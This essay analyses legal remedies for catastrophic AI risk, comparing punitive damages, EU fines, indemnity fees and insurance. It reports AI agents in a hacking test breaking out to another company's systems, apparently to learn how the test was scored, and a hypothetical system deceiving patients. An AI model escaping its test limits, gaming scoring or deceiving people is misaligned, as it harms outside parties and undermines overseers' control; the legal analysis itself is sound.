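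These are reasonable guesses about AI systems, but nobody knows how often they would be correct. The proposal could also make warnings less informative. A developer might train its system not to deceive patients in ways they would notice, which would prevent lawsuits without reducing the system's underlying tendency to deceive. Weil regards this as a possible failure too. He relies on the formula to reward only measures that reduce *N*, but a developer that eliminates the near misses never faces a jury that could estimate *N*.

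### Developers that hide near misses

Ramakrishnan's main concern is that liability gives developers a reason not to look for risks or disclose them. Test results can help a plaintiff prove the developer knew about a danger, which makes punitive damages more likely. The same problem exists for drugs and chemicals, but regulators often require their manufacturers to run tests. He thinks the problem is worse for AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies that build it.

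Risk-scaled damages would make the incentive to hide near misses much stronger. A developer that successfully hides the near miss avoids €200 million in compensation under ordinary liability, but €10.2 billion under Weil's proposal. If investigators discover half of all hidden near misses, a developer that is caught would have to owe €20.4 billion, slightly more than it has, for hiding to cost as much as disclosure. Weil's rule that developers are responsible for risks they should have known about gives them less reason to avoid testing, but it does not help if nobody learns that a near miss happened.

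Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could use extra damages to encourage disclosure. A developer that wrongfully injures someone would pay an additional sum to the victim or the government if it did not discover and disclose the incident, or did not take reasonable measures to do so. He proposes similar penalties for developers that did not employ independent investigators. Courts could apply these penalties much more easily than *N*, because they would only have to decide what the developer did after the incident or which auditors it had hired. But the penalties do not charge the developer for the catastrophic risk itself, and he doubts that they would be enough without regulation.

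He also warns that between an accident and the judgment, a developer that expects to go bankrupt may take even greater risks, because it has little left to lose and only a large profit could save it. Adding €10 billion to the bill after a near miss would put more developers in that position.

### Should regulators do this instead?

Weil wrote his 2024 article in reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had argued in *Lawfare* that tort law should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. According to Weil, they objected that tort law could not deal adequately with very large harms, that strict liability might hinder innovation, and that courts would adapt too slowly.

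He answers that near-miss damages are designed for very large harms, and that legislation could act faster than courts. He also argues that strict liability discourages innovation only when a project's risks exceed its benefits. If AI brings benefits that developers cannot charge for, he thinks governments should subsidise those benefits rather than let developers impose risks on other people for free. Ramakrishnan remains unconvinced in his 2026 article, because courts can consider those wider benefits under negligence but not under strict liability.

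Weil's strongest argument is that a regulator also has to estimate the risk, and before anything has gone wrong. The regulator must then work out which precautions would help, whereas liability leaves this to the developer.

But a regulator often needs a less precise estimate than a jury does. The €100 million precaution is worth requiring if the expected harm is more than €200 million, so a regulator that is sure of this does not have to decide whether the figure is €1 billion or €10 billion. A jury using Weil's formula has to name a figure, and the whole award depends on it. Liability is therefore more useful where nobody outside the company knows what to require, and regulation for precautions already known to work.

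Ramakrishnan has moved towards regulation. In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the United States should build on tort law, because dangerous abilities had not yet appeared and detailed rules might be premature. By 2026 he thought such abilities were emerging and that independent experts or officials urgently needed the power to check developers' safety work. Weil accepts that regulation should fill some gaps, for example in protecting the most advanced models from theft by foreign governments.

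### Would the Hugging Face intrusion qualify?

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The intrusion has the main features of a near-miss case because the agents went beyond the test's limits and harmed another company but did not cause a catastrophe.

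Under Hanson's formula, the damages would depend heavily on interpretation. The agents acted as agents and could do a wide range of tasks, so *N* is at least 2. A jury might also find that OpenAI monitored them negligently, that they fought their owner for control by evading its restrictions, and that they stole property if they copied any data. That would make *N* 5. If the harm were €2 million, with the same *M* and *F* as before, OpenAI would owe €12 million if *N* were 2 and €96 million if it were 5.

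Under Weil's formula, the court would have to estimate how much catastrophic risk OpenAI should have foreseen when it started the test. OpenAI could argue that the agents' only goal was to do well in the test and that they would have gone no further. Weil accepts that a defendant may have risked little if it can prove it was confident that its system had such narrow goals, but he doubts that many defendants could prove this. The plaintiff would reply that agents that would break into another company to understand a test could do much worse in pursuit of a more important goal.

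Hugging Face would first need a valid claim. Ramakrishnan notes that American product liability applies only to products that a company sells or distributes, so it would not cover a model that escapes from an internal test. Negligence law would cover it, but gives limited protection against purely financial loss. He wants courts to extend negligence liability to AI behaviour that closely resembles serious wrongdoing by a person, which would probably include hacking. Under existing law, punitive damages would also require proof that OpenAI was at least reckless about the risk of an escape.

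The case for risk-scaled damages is more complicated here because this happened during a safety test. Developers run such tests to discover dangerous abilities before release, and they might run fewer if an accident in testing could cost them billions of euros. A court could reduce this problem by awarding damages only for the additional risk that poor isolation created. Developers would then have a reason to seal their test environments properly, because testing the same agents in a sealed environment would add nothing to what they owe.

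## Could European law accept damages scaled to risk?

Weil wrote his formula for American courts, which already award punitive damages. A European legislature would have to fit risk-scaled damages into a legal system that mostly rejects awards above the claimant's loss. It could meet several objections by changing the design, but some of the changes conflict, and the version most likely to be accepted looks more like a fine than damages.

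Very little European scholarship discusses punitive damages for AI. Most work on AI liability is about who should be liable and what victims should have to prove. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for its legal affairs committee, recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) mentions only in passing that views differ on whether private law can have punitive functions. Weil writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that most objections to his proposals come from people who doubt either the catastrophic risk or the politics, but a European lawyer could accept that the risk is real and still object.

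### Paying the extra money to a fund

The patient in the clinical trial lost €2 million, and Weil's formula would give her another €50 million. Paying the extra money to a public fund would fully answer the objection that she receives a windfall, and both Weil and Hanson accept something similar.

A fund would also simplify the formula. Most of the formula's terms only divide *N*, the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, among the plaintiffs. If one fund receives the whole amount, the court does not need to know the patient's share of the harm or how closely her injury relates to the catastrophic risk. It needs only *N*, which was €10 billion in the example, and one court can decide that figure once instead of leaving it to a series of juries.

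Someone still has to bring the claim. The patient would sue for her €2 million, but under strict liability she could win without finding out how dangerous the system was. The evidence about *N* might therefore never reach a court unless a prosecutor, a regulator or an association looked for it.

The fund also strengthens the other objections. Vichnievsky and Gosselin accepted that the French civil penalty was a punishment even though no victim would receive the money, so a payment to a fund would also have to be necessary, proportionate and clearly defined by law.

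### An amount the developer can foresee

Weil's formula would have the most trouble meeting the last of these requirements. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he concedes that *N* may have no "uniquely correct value", and the two experts in the previous section disagreed by a factor of 100. Courts tolerate rough estimates when compensating a victim, because otherwise she would bear the loss, but they are much less willing to rely on them when punishing a defendant.

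In 2002, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a "property penalty" that judges could impose under a statute against organised crime, limited only by the value of the offender's assets. The court found that the legislature had given judges too little guidance on when to impose the penalty and how large to make it. An award based on *N* has the same defect. For a developer with €20 billion in assets, the only practical limit on the award is the value of those assets.

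European law would more readily accept a tariff set by statute. Hanson's formula is already close to one, since a parliament could write the fixed sum, the multiplier and the list of warning signs into law. A developer could then see in advance how much each warning sign would add to the damages. The parliament would have to define the signs more carefully than Hanson does. French constitutional judges have accepted fairly vague phrases before, and would probably accept a carefully defined tariff with a maximum, but German judges would expect more detail.

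But a tariff also has to change what developers do. Suppose the law halves the extra payment for a developer that has taken the €100 million precaution from the earlier examples, and the chance of a near miss is 10 per cent. If the near miss causes €2 million of harm, Hanson's formula adds €46 million, so the precaution saves only €2.3 million on average. If it causes €200 million of harm, the formula adds about €3 billion, and the precaution saves about €150 million. A tariff set as a multiple of the harm therefore justifies the precaution only when near misses cause a lot of harm, although a near miss that causes little harm can reveal just as much danger.

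Parliament could instead fix the extra payment at a flat sum, but the developer would buy the precaution only if that sum exceeded €2 billion. After an accident that caused €2 million of harm, the payment would be more than a thousand times the loss. Under Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, penalties must not be disproportionate to the offence, and a government would have to justify this one by pointing to a catastrophe that did not happen. That would require an estimate of the catastrophic risk, so parliament would have to estimate *N* instead of the jury.

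Independent evaluators could instead estimate *N* before each release. The developer would then know the amount when deciding whether to go ahead, and the court could not judge the risk with hindsight. This seems the best answer to the legality objection. However, it requires an official estimate for every advanced model, and a state with such estimates could charge developers without waiting for an accident.

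### Punishing a developer that took proper care

Weil wants developers to pay compensation and risk-scaled damages without proof of fault. European law allows compensation without fault, but punishing someone who was not at fault is much harder to justify, though sometimes possible.

The European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Salabiaku v France* (1988) that states may in principle punish an act without proof of intent or negligence, within reasonable limits. The Court of Justice accepted in *Hansen* (1990) that Denmark could fine an employer whose driver had broken the rules on driving hours, even if the employer was not to blame. The sums at stake in these cases, which involved a customs offence and a road transport fine, were far below billions of euros.

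Germany is stricter. In 1966 its Constitutional Court considered the case of a company fined for disobeying a civil court's order, and held that the constitution forbids punishment without fault. The principle therefore applies to civil sanctions that resemble punishment, and a company can face them only if the people who run it were at fault.

EU law has also moved towards requiring fault for its largest fines. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice held that regulators can fine a company under the GDPR only for an intentional or negligent breach. The AI Act sets the same condition for fines on providers of general-purpose models.

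The obvious change is to keep strict liability for the patient's €2 million and require at least negligence for anything beyond it. Weil would lose part of his case, because he wants developers to look for precautions that no court could yet identify. He might not lose much if courts adopt Ramakrishnan's view that releasing a system with uncontrollable dangerous behaviour can itself be negligent. The developers who avoided the extra damages would then mostly be those that had tested carefully and had good reasons to release.

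Weil's formula contains something similar to fault, since it measures *N* by what the developer knew or should have known. But a developer can know about a risk and still be right to take it. For example, a developer may correctly foresee €10 billion of expected harm from a medical model and release it, bringing patients €15 billion of benefits. If no further precaution was worth its cost, the developer behaved well but would still owe €10 billion after a near miss.

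### Risk-scaled damages on top of an AI Act fine

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. If a court then orders it to pay €10 billion in damages for the same events, the developer will argue that it is being punished twice.

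Article 50 of the Charter forbids a second criminal trial or punishment for the same offence. The Court of Justice decides whether a sanction is criminal using criteria like those from *Engel*. It gives little weight to the label in national law, so calling the payment "damages" would not help keep it outside Article 50.

The Court of Justice applied these criteria in *Volkswagen Group Italia* (2023). An Italian authority had fined Volkswagen €5 million for unfair commercial practices after the company installed software in diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. The Court held that such a fine is criminal, whatever Italian law calls it, if it is severe and has a punitive purpose, and it regarded a possible fine of €5 million as severe. An order to pay €10 billion would easily meet the severity criterion, so whether it was criminal would depend on whether its purpose was punitive.

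Article 50 of the Charter applies only if both decisions concern the same facts, not merely similar ones. If the Commission fines the developer for failing to report an incident, a later claim over the release of the model concerns different facts. If the fine and the claim both rest on the same missing safety evaluation, the facts overlap. The Charter also might not cover a purely national claim, because it binds member states only when they implement EU law.

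Even when the facts are the same, EU law sometimes allows two punishments. Wahl (2025), in *ECJ*, describes the case of Engie România, a gas supplier that obscured its price changes. An energy regulator fined it about €160,000 and a consumer authority another €30,000. The Court of Justice indicated that both fines could probably stand. The conditions were that:

- clear rules let a company predict which conduct could lead to two sets of proceedings
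- the authorities coordinate their proceedings and act at about the same time
- the penalties together match the seriousness of the offences

Wahl does not think these conditions are very strict. A statute on risk-scaled damages could meet the first condition by stating when a claim may follow an AI Act fine. It could meet the last by deducting the fine from the damages, so that the developer with a €300 million fine would owe €9.7 billion more. Coordination would be the hardest condition to meet, because the Romanian authorities exchanged information with each other, whereas a civil court has no such relationship with the Commission. The court could suspend the claim during the Commission's investigation and then use the Commission's evidence, but the injured patients should not have to wait for their compensation.

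Without such rules, a small fine could block a much larger claim. German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion two years after the Italian authority fined it. Volkswagen paid the German fine and gave up its right to appeal, so that decision became final while the Italian case was still in court. The Court of Justice held that this could prevent Italy from upholding its earlier fine. An AI developer facing a €10 billion claim would have a strong reason to accept a €300 million fine quickly.

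England has faced the same conflict between a regulator's fine and private claims. In *Devenish* (2007), victims of a vitamins cartel sought exemplary damages from companies that the Commission had already dealt with. The judge, Lewison, refused, saying that fines and exemplary damages "serve the same aim" (quoted in Centre for Competition Policy, 2012). In the later case *2 Travel v Cardiff Bus*, the bus company had not been fined, and the tribunal added exemplary damages because it thought £33,819 in compensation was insufficient for such cynical conduct. If European courts treated AI in the same way, risk-scaled damages would be available mainly when regulators had not imposed a fine.

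### Is the expected harm a price?

Supporters of risk-scaled damages could avoid most of these problems by showing that the money is not a punishment. *N* depends on the expected harm, not on the managers' malice or the company's wealth. A developer with a valuable model may impose the risk as long as it pays for it. On this view, €10 billion is the price of a risk that other people bear, just as an electricity bill is the price of the power a factory uses. The factory owes the bill whether or not it was at fault, and a fine for something else does not reduce it.

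This is a good argument, and it fits Wagner's distinction between deterrence and retribution. It also has some support in the case law, because the Court of Justice does not regard a measure as criminal if it merely repairs the damage.

However, a price is something everyone who takes the goods has to pay. Suppose ten developers each impose €10 billion of expected harm, and each has a 10 per cent chance of a near miss. On average, one developer has a near miss and pays €10 billion while the other nine pay nothing, so developers as a group pay a tenth of the price. If the court corrects this by charging the unlucky developer €100 billion, that developer pays for all ten. Ordinary compensation also depends on luck, but there the defendant pays because somebody has suffered a loss of that size.

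Courts would also check whether the amount follows the expected harm. In the Volkswagen case, the Italian government argued that its fine was meant only to remove the company's unfair advantage. The judges were not persuaded, because the fine increased with the gravity and duration of the breach. It also had a maximum of €5 million and, for some practices, a minimum of €50,000, so it would often fail to match that advantage. A capped tariff for near misses would be easy to foresee, but it would share these features and so look like a penalty. The legislature's alternative, an uncapped award based on *N*, looks most like a price but is the hardest to foresee.

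The German fine in that case suggests a partial solution. Prosecutors stated that €5 million of the €1 billion was punishment and the rest removed Volkswagen's economic advantage. A court could similarly separate the part of an award that reflects expected harm from any part that reflects the developer's misconduct, and only the second part would need a finding of fault. The analogy is imperfect because expected harm is an estimate, while a company's economic advantage is money it has already received.

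Calling the sum a price also raises the question of who should receive it. Wendehorst, an Austrian legal scholar, explains in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that liability always needs a reason to shift a loss from the person who suffered it to the person who caused it. The patient's €2 million is such a loss, but *N* consists of harm that nobody has suffered, and almost all of the risk fell on people other than the patient.

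European law has relaxed the rule that claimants can sue only over harm to themselves. Since 2016, the French Civil Code has let the state, local authorities and associations claim for environmental damage that no individual has suffered. The court must normally order repair of the damage, and any money awarded must go towards that repair. Letting a public body sue on behalf of everyone an AI system endangered would be only slightly more unusual.

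Dropping the requirement of harm would be harder. The Court of Justice has come closest in *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case about pacemakers and defibrillators that might fail. The manufacturer had found that one component made some pacemakers 17 to 20 times more likely to fail than normal. The court held that a device from such a group could count as defective without proof that the individual device was faulty, and that the manufacturer had to pay for replacement operations where necessary, even if the device had not yet failed.

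But the manufacturer paid the cost of removing the risk, not a share of the deaths that might have happened. Similarly, a court could make an AI developer pay for operations that patients needed because its system had chosen an unsafe implant. Once the developer has withdrawn the clinical trial system, however, there is no such cost to recover for the 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe. By the time the case is heard, everyone knows that the catastrophe did not happen.

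The price argument therefore supports a public charge on risk better than it supports damages. It gives a reason for a developer to pay €10 billion for taking the risk, or €1 billion each time it takes a tenth of that risk, but no reason for the developer to pay only after an accident or for a tort court to order the payment.

### Who could enact it?

The EU has no general power to legislate on tort law. Wendehorst notes that, outside product liability and a few other areas, tort law has largely been left to the member states. The European Parliament and Council based the new Product Liability Directive on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows laws that improve the internal market. Parliament had already cited Article 114 in 2020, when it asked the Commission to propose an AI liability law.

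In a 2000 case on tobacco advertising, the Court of Justice held that Article 114 does not give the EU a general power to regulate the market. A law based on it has to remove real obstacles to trade or distortions of competition. If France and Italy adopted different tariffs for AI near misses, the EU could plausibly step in to harmonise them. If no country had such a tariff, the EU would have to argue that different national laws were likely to emerge.

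Treating the payment as a price rather than a punishment could create a problem, because Article 114 excludes taxes. A payment that every developer owes to a public fund, regardless of fault, might well count as one. Harmonising indirect taxes usually requires all 27 governments to agree, so a country with an ambitious AI company could block the proposal. A civil penalty for negligent developers would be easier to base on Article 114 but would have to satisfy the rules on punishment.

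A national parliament could introduce damages scaled to risk on its own, but Article 3 of the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) bars stricter national rules on liability for defective products. This full harmonisation blocks only some designs for such damages, because the directive allows claims on grounds other than a product's defectiveness. The Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, already allowed such claims.

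The Court of Justice interpreted the 1985 directive in a similar way. In *González Sánchez* (2002), a Spanish woman who said a blood transfusion had infected her with hepatitis C wanted to rely on an older consumer law that was more generous than the directive. The court held that a country could not keep a more generous liability rule with the same basis as the directive, but that claims based on fault or hidden defects remained available. A parliament considering risk-scaled damages would therefore have to distinguish between several types of claim:

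- If the patient sues under the directive, a national law could not add €50 million to her award.
- If she sues in negligence, it probably could.
- If the victim is a company, the directive does not apply. In 2009 the Court of Justice let France extend strict liability to a fire caused by a hospital's generator, because the damage was to property used professionally.
- If a prosecutor requests a penalty for a public fund, the directive probably does not apply either, since it deals with what injured people can recover.

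The Court of Justice has not ruled on the last type. France evidently saw no conflict, because its 2025 civil penalty covers manufacturers like any other business. A national law that made developers strictly liable because AI is a dangerous activity, rather than because a product is defective, would be more doubtful. Many accidents would involve both a dangerous activity and a defective product, so a developer could argue that the new law was really a stricter form of product liability.

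National law is therefore freest to adopt a penalty that requires fault and goes to a fund. These two features also answer the fault and windfall objections.

### A €50 million award in three countries

If the legislature does nothing, the patient could still bring the claim as Weil designed it, asking for €2 million for her loss and €50 million in risk-scaled damages. No European court has decided such a case, but existing decisions suggest what would happen if she sued at home, or if she first won in California and then sought enforcement at home. The last column assumes that California had passed a statute fixing punitive damages at 25 times the loss.

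| Country | Domestic claim | Californian judgment using Weil's formula | Californian judgment under a fixed multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €2 million | €2 million | €2 million |
| France | €2 million, and possibly a penalty paid to the fund | €2 million if she requests it separately | Probably the same |
| Italy | €2 million | €2 million | €2 million or €52 million |

A German judge hearing her claim could increase her compensation for pain somewhat if the developer had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, but German law would not allow an increase of €50 million. If she instead asked a German court to enforce the Californian judgment, it would enforce the compensation and refuse the rest. The exceptions in the 1992 decision would not cover the rest, because *N* measures neither losses that are hard to prove nor the developer's profit.

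In France, she would also receive €2 million in a domestic claim. Since the system harmed several patients, the prosecutor could request a civil penalty if the developer had deliberately broken a legal duty in order to save money. The penalty is capped at five times the profit, so it could reach €50 million only if the developer had gained at least €10 million. The patient would receive none of the penalty.

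The Californian judgment would probably fail the French test of proportionality. The punitive part is 25 times her loss, and the court in *Fountaine Pajot* refused an award about equal to the loss. Comparing the award with the loss of her life instead would reduce the ratio to five, but no French court has accepted such a comparison. She would also have to explain whose conduct was so serious. The AI system deceived the patients, but a European judge would look at the developer's conduct, and the developer may only have failed to notice the deception.

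Paying the €50 million to a fund might not help with enforcement. If California claimed the money for its own fund, a French or German court might treat the claim as a foreign state's penalty, which courts traditionally do not collect. The patient would do better under a split-recovery statute that lets her obtain the whole judgment and pay the state its share later.

Italy is the only one of the three where the design of the Californian law could change the result. Under Italian law, the claimant could recover only her loss. Benini explains that Article 23 of the Italian constitution requires a statute for any financial obligation, including a civil sanction meant to punish or deter, and Italy has none for AI near misses. Italian courts would probably also refuse to enforce a Californian award based on Weil's formula, because no company could have calculated *N* from the text of the law.

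A fixed multiple of 25 would be as foreseeable as the treble damages that the Italian Supreme Court enforced in November 2025. If the judges again assumed that the Californian legislature had dealt with proportionality, they would have to enforce the full €52 million. Under Benini's approach, they would ask whether 25 times the loss is proportionate by Italian standards. Benini notes that neither Italian legislation nor case law gives clear guidance on the acceptable ratio, so the patient's lawyers could not predict whether the patient would recover €2 million or €52 million.

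## What could make developers pay for catastrophic risk without punitive damages?

A court can award risk-scaled damages only after a smaller accident has happened, and only if it is willing to award more than the claimant's loss. Fines, a fee paid to the state for each training run, compulsory insurance and orders to stop a dangerous activity require neither, and Europe already has or could adopt them. It could also make developers strictly liable for ordinary compensation only. The table compares these options with risk-scaled damages.

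| | Does the developer pay before a catastrophe? | Does the payment grow with the risk? | Who estimates the risk? | Does it fit civil-law principles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss damages | Only after a smaller accident | Yes, up to the developer's assets | A court | Poorly |
| AI Act fine | Yes, after a breach | Only up to 3% of turnover | The developer, with checks by the Commission | Yes |
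| State indemnity fee | Yes, for each training run | Yes, with no upper limit | Experts in a survey | Yes, but probably as a tax |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes, through the premium | Up to the insured sum | The insurer | Yes |
| Strict liability alone | No | Up to the developer's assets or a legal cap | The developer, for its own planning | Yes |
| Order to stop or repair | No payment, but the cost comes early | Not directly | A court or the Commission | Yes |

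### Fines under the AI Act

For a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, the 3 per cent ceiling on AI Act fines is €900 million, whether its model created €10 million or €10 billion of expected harm. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million and an equally dangerous model could be fined at most €15 million.

This can still be enough for precautions that the law clearly requires. If the €100 million precaution from the earlier examples were one of them, skipping it would cost more on average than taking it once the chance of a maximum fine exceeded 11 per cent. The developer could be fined even if no accident had happened. But a developer would not spend €1 billion only to avoid a €900 million fine, even if the money halved a €10 billion risk.

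Few of the objections to punitive damages apply to these fines. Victims don't receive the money, and the European Commission has to find intent or negligence. Under *Article 101*, it must also send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, so the Commission doesn't have to estimate the cost of a catastrophe. It can also fine a provider that withholds documents or refuses access to its model, which gives developers some reason to disclose what they would hide from a court.

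The Commission has had enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some requests concerned the safety and security of models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

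In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it later asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission received the replies on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January, though a Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* noted that no sanction had yet followed.

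The Commission may be unable to fine anyone for these incidents. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Act exempts some research, the models were in internal tests, and lawyers dispute whether the act applies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument is plausible because providers of the riskiest models must assess and reduce the risks of developing them, but no court has ruled on it.

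In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament identified a further weakness. The most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, and the EU has little capacity to check these declarations. The letter urges EU leaders to enforce the rules fully, including through fines and removal from the market. Fines will not deter developers who do not expect to be fined, just as they will not be deterred by damages that nobody can collect.

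### A fee for each training run

Trout, who criticised Weil's use of punitive damages, would charge developers before a model exists. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of effective compute (the number of calculations, adjusted for better algorithms) would have to buy an indemnity from the government. A government agency would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would provide the probabilities.

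If the survey estimate of the probability of the €100 trillion catastrophe was 1 in 10,000, the fee would be €10 billion, and the developer would buy the €100 million precaution to halve the fee. It would have the same incentive as a developer that could pay for the catastrophe, without anyone having to be injured first.

Getting honest answers is difficult, so Trout relies on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers the question and also predicts how the others will answer. Experts are then paid if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if the experts predict that 20 per cent of them will put the risk above 1 in 10,000 and 30 per cent do, the people who gave that answer earn a reward.

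This favours honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will expect more of her colleagues to share that view than the rest of the group expects. So she will expect her honest answer to be the surprisingly common one, provided she thinks most of the others are honest too.

A developer might save far more by understating the risk than it would earn by answering the survey honestly. Trout suggests either raising the rewards greatly or ignoring a developer's answer when calculating its own fee. Under the second rule, a developer that understated the risk would only lower its competitors' fees, but it might exaggerate the risk to raise them. Trout would also fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers and have independent experts greatly outnumber developers in the survey.

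He would spend the proceeds partly on safety research, which developers underfund because their competitors benefit from it too. Developers would contribute to the projects they found useful, and the government would top up each project until its total equalled the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions, a formula called quadratic financing. If four developers give €1 million each, the project receives €16 million, of which the government pays €12 million. If one developer gives €4 million alone, the government adds nothing. A developer that secretly split its €4 million equally among four shell companies would attract €12 million of public money, so the government would have to watch for this.

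A survey of honest experts could still set the wrong fee. Suppose nine experts put the probability at 1 in 1,000,000 and the tenth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 10,000, which gives a fee of €10 billion, while the median gives €100 million. The proposal does not specify which to use, and no one will learn in time which experts were right. Trout concedes that both the survey method and the funding formula need more testing.

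Trout criticises the American fees for nuclear indemnities because they depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so operators could not reduce them by being more careful. But he recommends a fee based on effective compute, and his sample survey question covers only the likelihood of a disaster for a model trained with a given amount of compute. Two developers with equally large models would then pay the same fee, even if only one had bought the €100 million precaution. To avoid this, the survey would have to cover each developer's own safety measures, which most outside experts know little about.

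A European version would have to deal with developers that train their models in the United States. The EU could instead charge them when they release a model in Europe, but by then the training would be over. Trout acknowledges that governments cannot pay for human extinction either, so in that case the indemnity is worth nothing to the victims and his scheme is only a tax on risk. That does not weaken the incentive, but it makes it harder to avoid needing all 27 governments to agree.

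### Insurance on the nuclear model

Europe has decades of experience with compulsory insurance for nuclear power, a technology that could cause a disaster. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, which covers much of western Europe, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable even if it was not at fault, and nobody else is liable, which lawyers call channelling. Victims do not have to work out whether the operator or the reactor's builder made the mistake, and insurers do not have to cover both. The Vienna Convention of 1963 takes the same approach for many other countries.

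Nuclear operators under the Paris Convention must have insurance or other financial security. Their minimum liability has been €700 million since 2022, and governments raise the total available to €1.5 billion under a supplementary convention. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at ¥21.5 trillion (about €175 billion), so €1.5 billion would cover less than 1 per cent of it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) concludes from past nuclear disasters that only governments can reliably ensure full compensation once claims exceed what private insurers can pay.

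In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes applying this model to AI. Developers alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and they would have to insure that liability. Channelling liability to developers would protect suppliers from cases like the one over jaw implants, which kept DuPont, a supplier, in litigation for ten years.

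He expects insurers to make developers safer, because American nuclear insurers did something similar. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases premiums partly on what it finds. When a utility ignored warnings from the nuclear industry's own inspection body, that body passed them to the utility's board and the regulator, which led to the chief executive's dismissal.

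The cap on cover limits how much insurance can achieve. In the catastrophe scenario, with cover of €200 billion and a 1 in 10,000 risk, the insurer's expected payout is €20 million. Halving the risk would reduce a fair premium by €10 million, so the developer would still refuse to pay €100 million for the precaution. It would buy the precaution only if the catastrophe had a probability above 1 in 1,000. That is better than the 1 in 100 threshold for an uninsured developer with €20 billion, but the developer would still not take the precaution against the rarest disasters. This suggests that a higher cap would make developers more careful, although Trout thinks that raising it far above $200 billion would reduce how much AI companies build without having that effect.

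Real premiums could be far above the actuarially fair price. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that catastrophic AI cover would cost more than 10 per cent of the policy limit each year, if insurers offered it at all. For €200 billion of cover, that would be at least €20 billion a year, or a thousand times the expected payout. An insurer that charged this much because it could not judge the risk would have little basis for giving a discount to a developer that reduced the risk.

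The best-known sceptics, the American scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or helped policyholders avoid liability through box-ticking and hiding information. Trout, who now works for a company that insures AI, accepts that this can happen. He expects a poorly designed mandate, with cover of around $100 million and many exclusions, to produce a price war among insurers, while the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries. He would therefore ban such subsidiaries and encourage developers to form one specialised insurer that they own together, which would give each a reason to watch the others.

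Trout's review of past cases suggests that insurers price catastrophes better when they know what they are insuring against. They have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic caught them by surprise. Trout points out that governments did not foresee these events either. The disagreement about AI is partly over whether a catastrophe would be one that insurers anticipated or one that surprised them, since people have described AI catastrophes in detail for years but none has happened.

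A legislature could also require developers to hold a minimum amount of capital. No insurer would then have to price the risk, but this would also remove an outside check on the developer's conduct. The minimum could not be set nearly high enough either, since the developer would need €2 trillion at stake before the precaution was worth buying. Shavell (2005) adds that minimum asset requirements can exclude companies whose work would do more good than harm.

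Compulsory insurance fits civil law well, and every European driver already has to buy it. A liability cap is harder to fit, because the new Product Liability Directive forbids caps on a manufacturer's liability. The directive excludes nuclear accidents covered by international conventions, and the EU would have to write a similar exception for AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns that an AI incident would be harder to define than a nuclear one. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) nevertheless considers civilian nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI.

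### Strict liability for ordinary compensation

Another possibility is to make developers strictly liable, so that they pay ordinary damages for harm their systems cause even if they were not at fault. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large risks from technology, proposed this in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023). The proposal covered general-purpose AI systems trained with more than 10^23 calculations, such as the 2023 model Llama 2.

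Fernandez argued that victims cannot prove fault in a system that even experts struggle to explain, and that judges cannot decide how much care is enough when no accepted standards exist. Developers of general-purpose models also use disclaimers to shift too much of the burden onto smaller companies that build on their models. Finally, strict liability gives a developer a reason to release fewer risky systems, whereas a developer that is liable only for carelessness can release as many as it likes if it takes every reasonable precaution.

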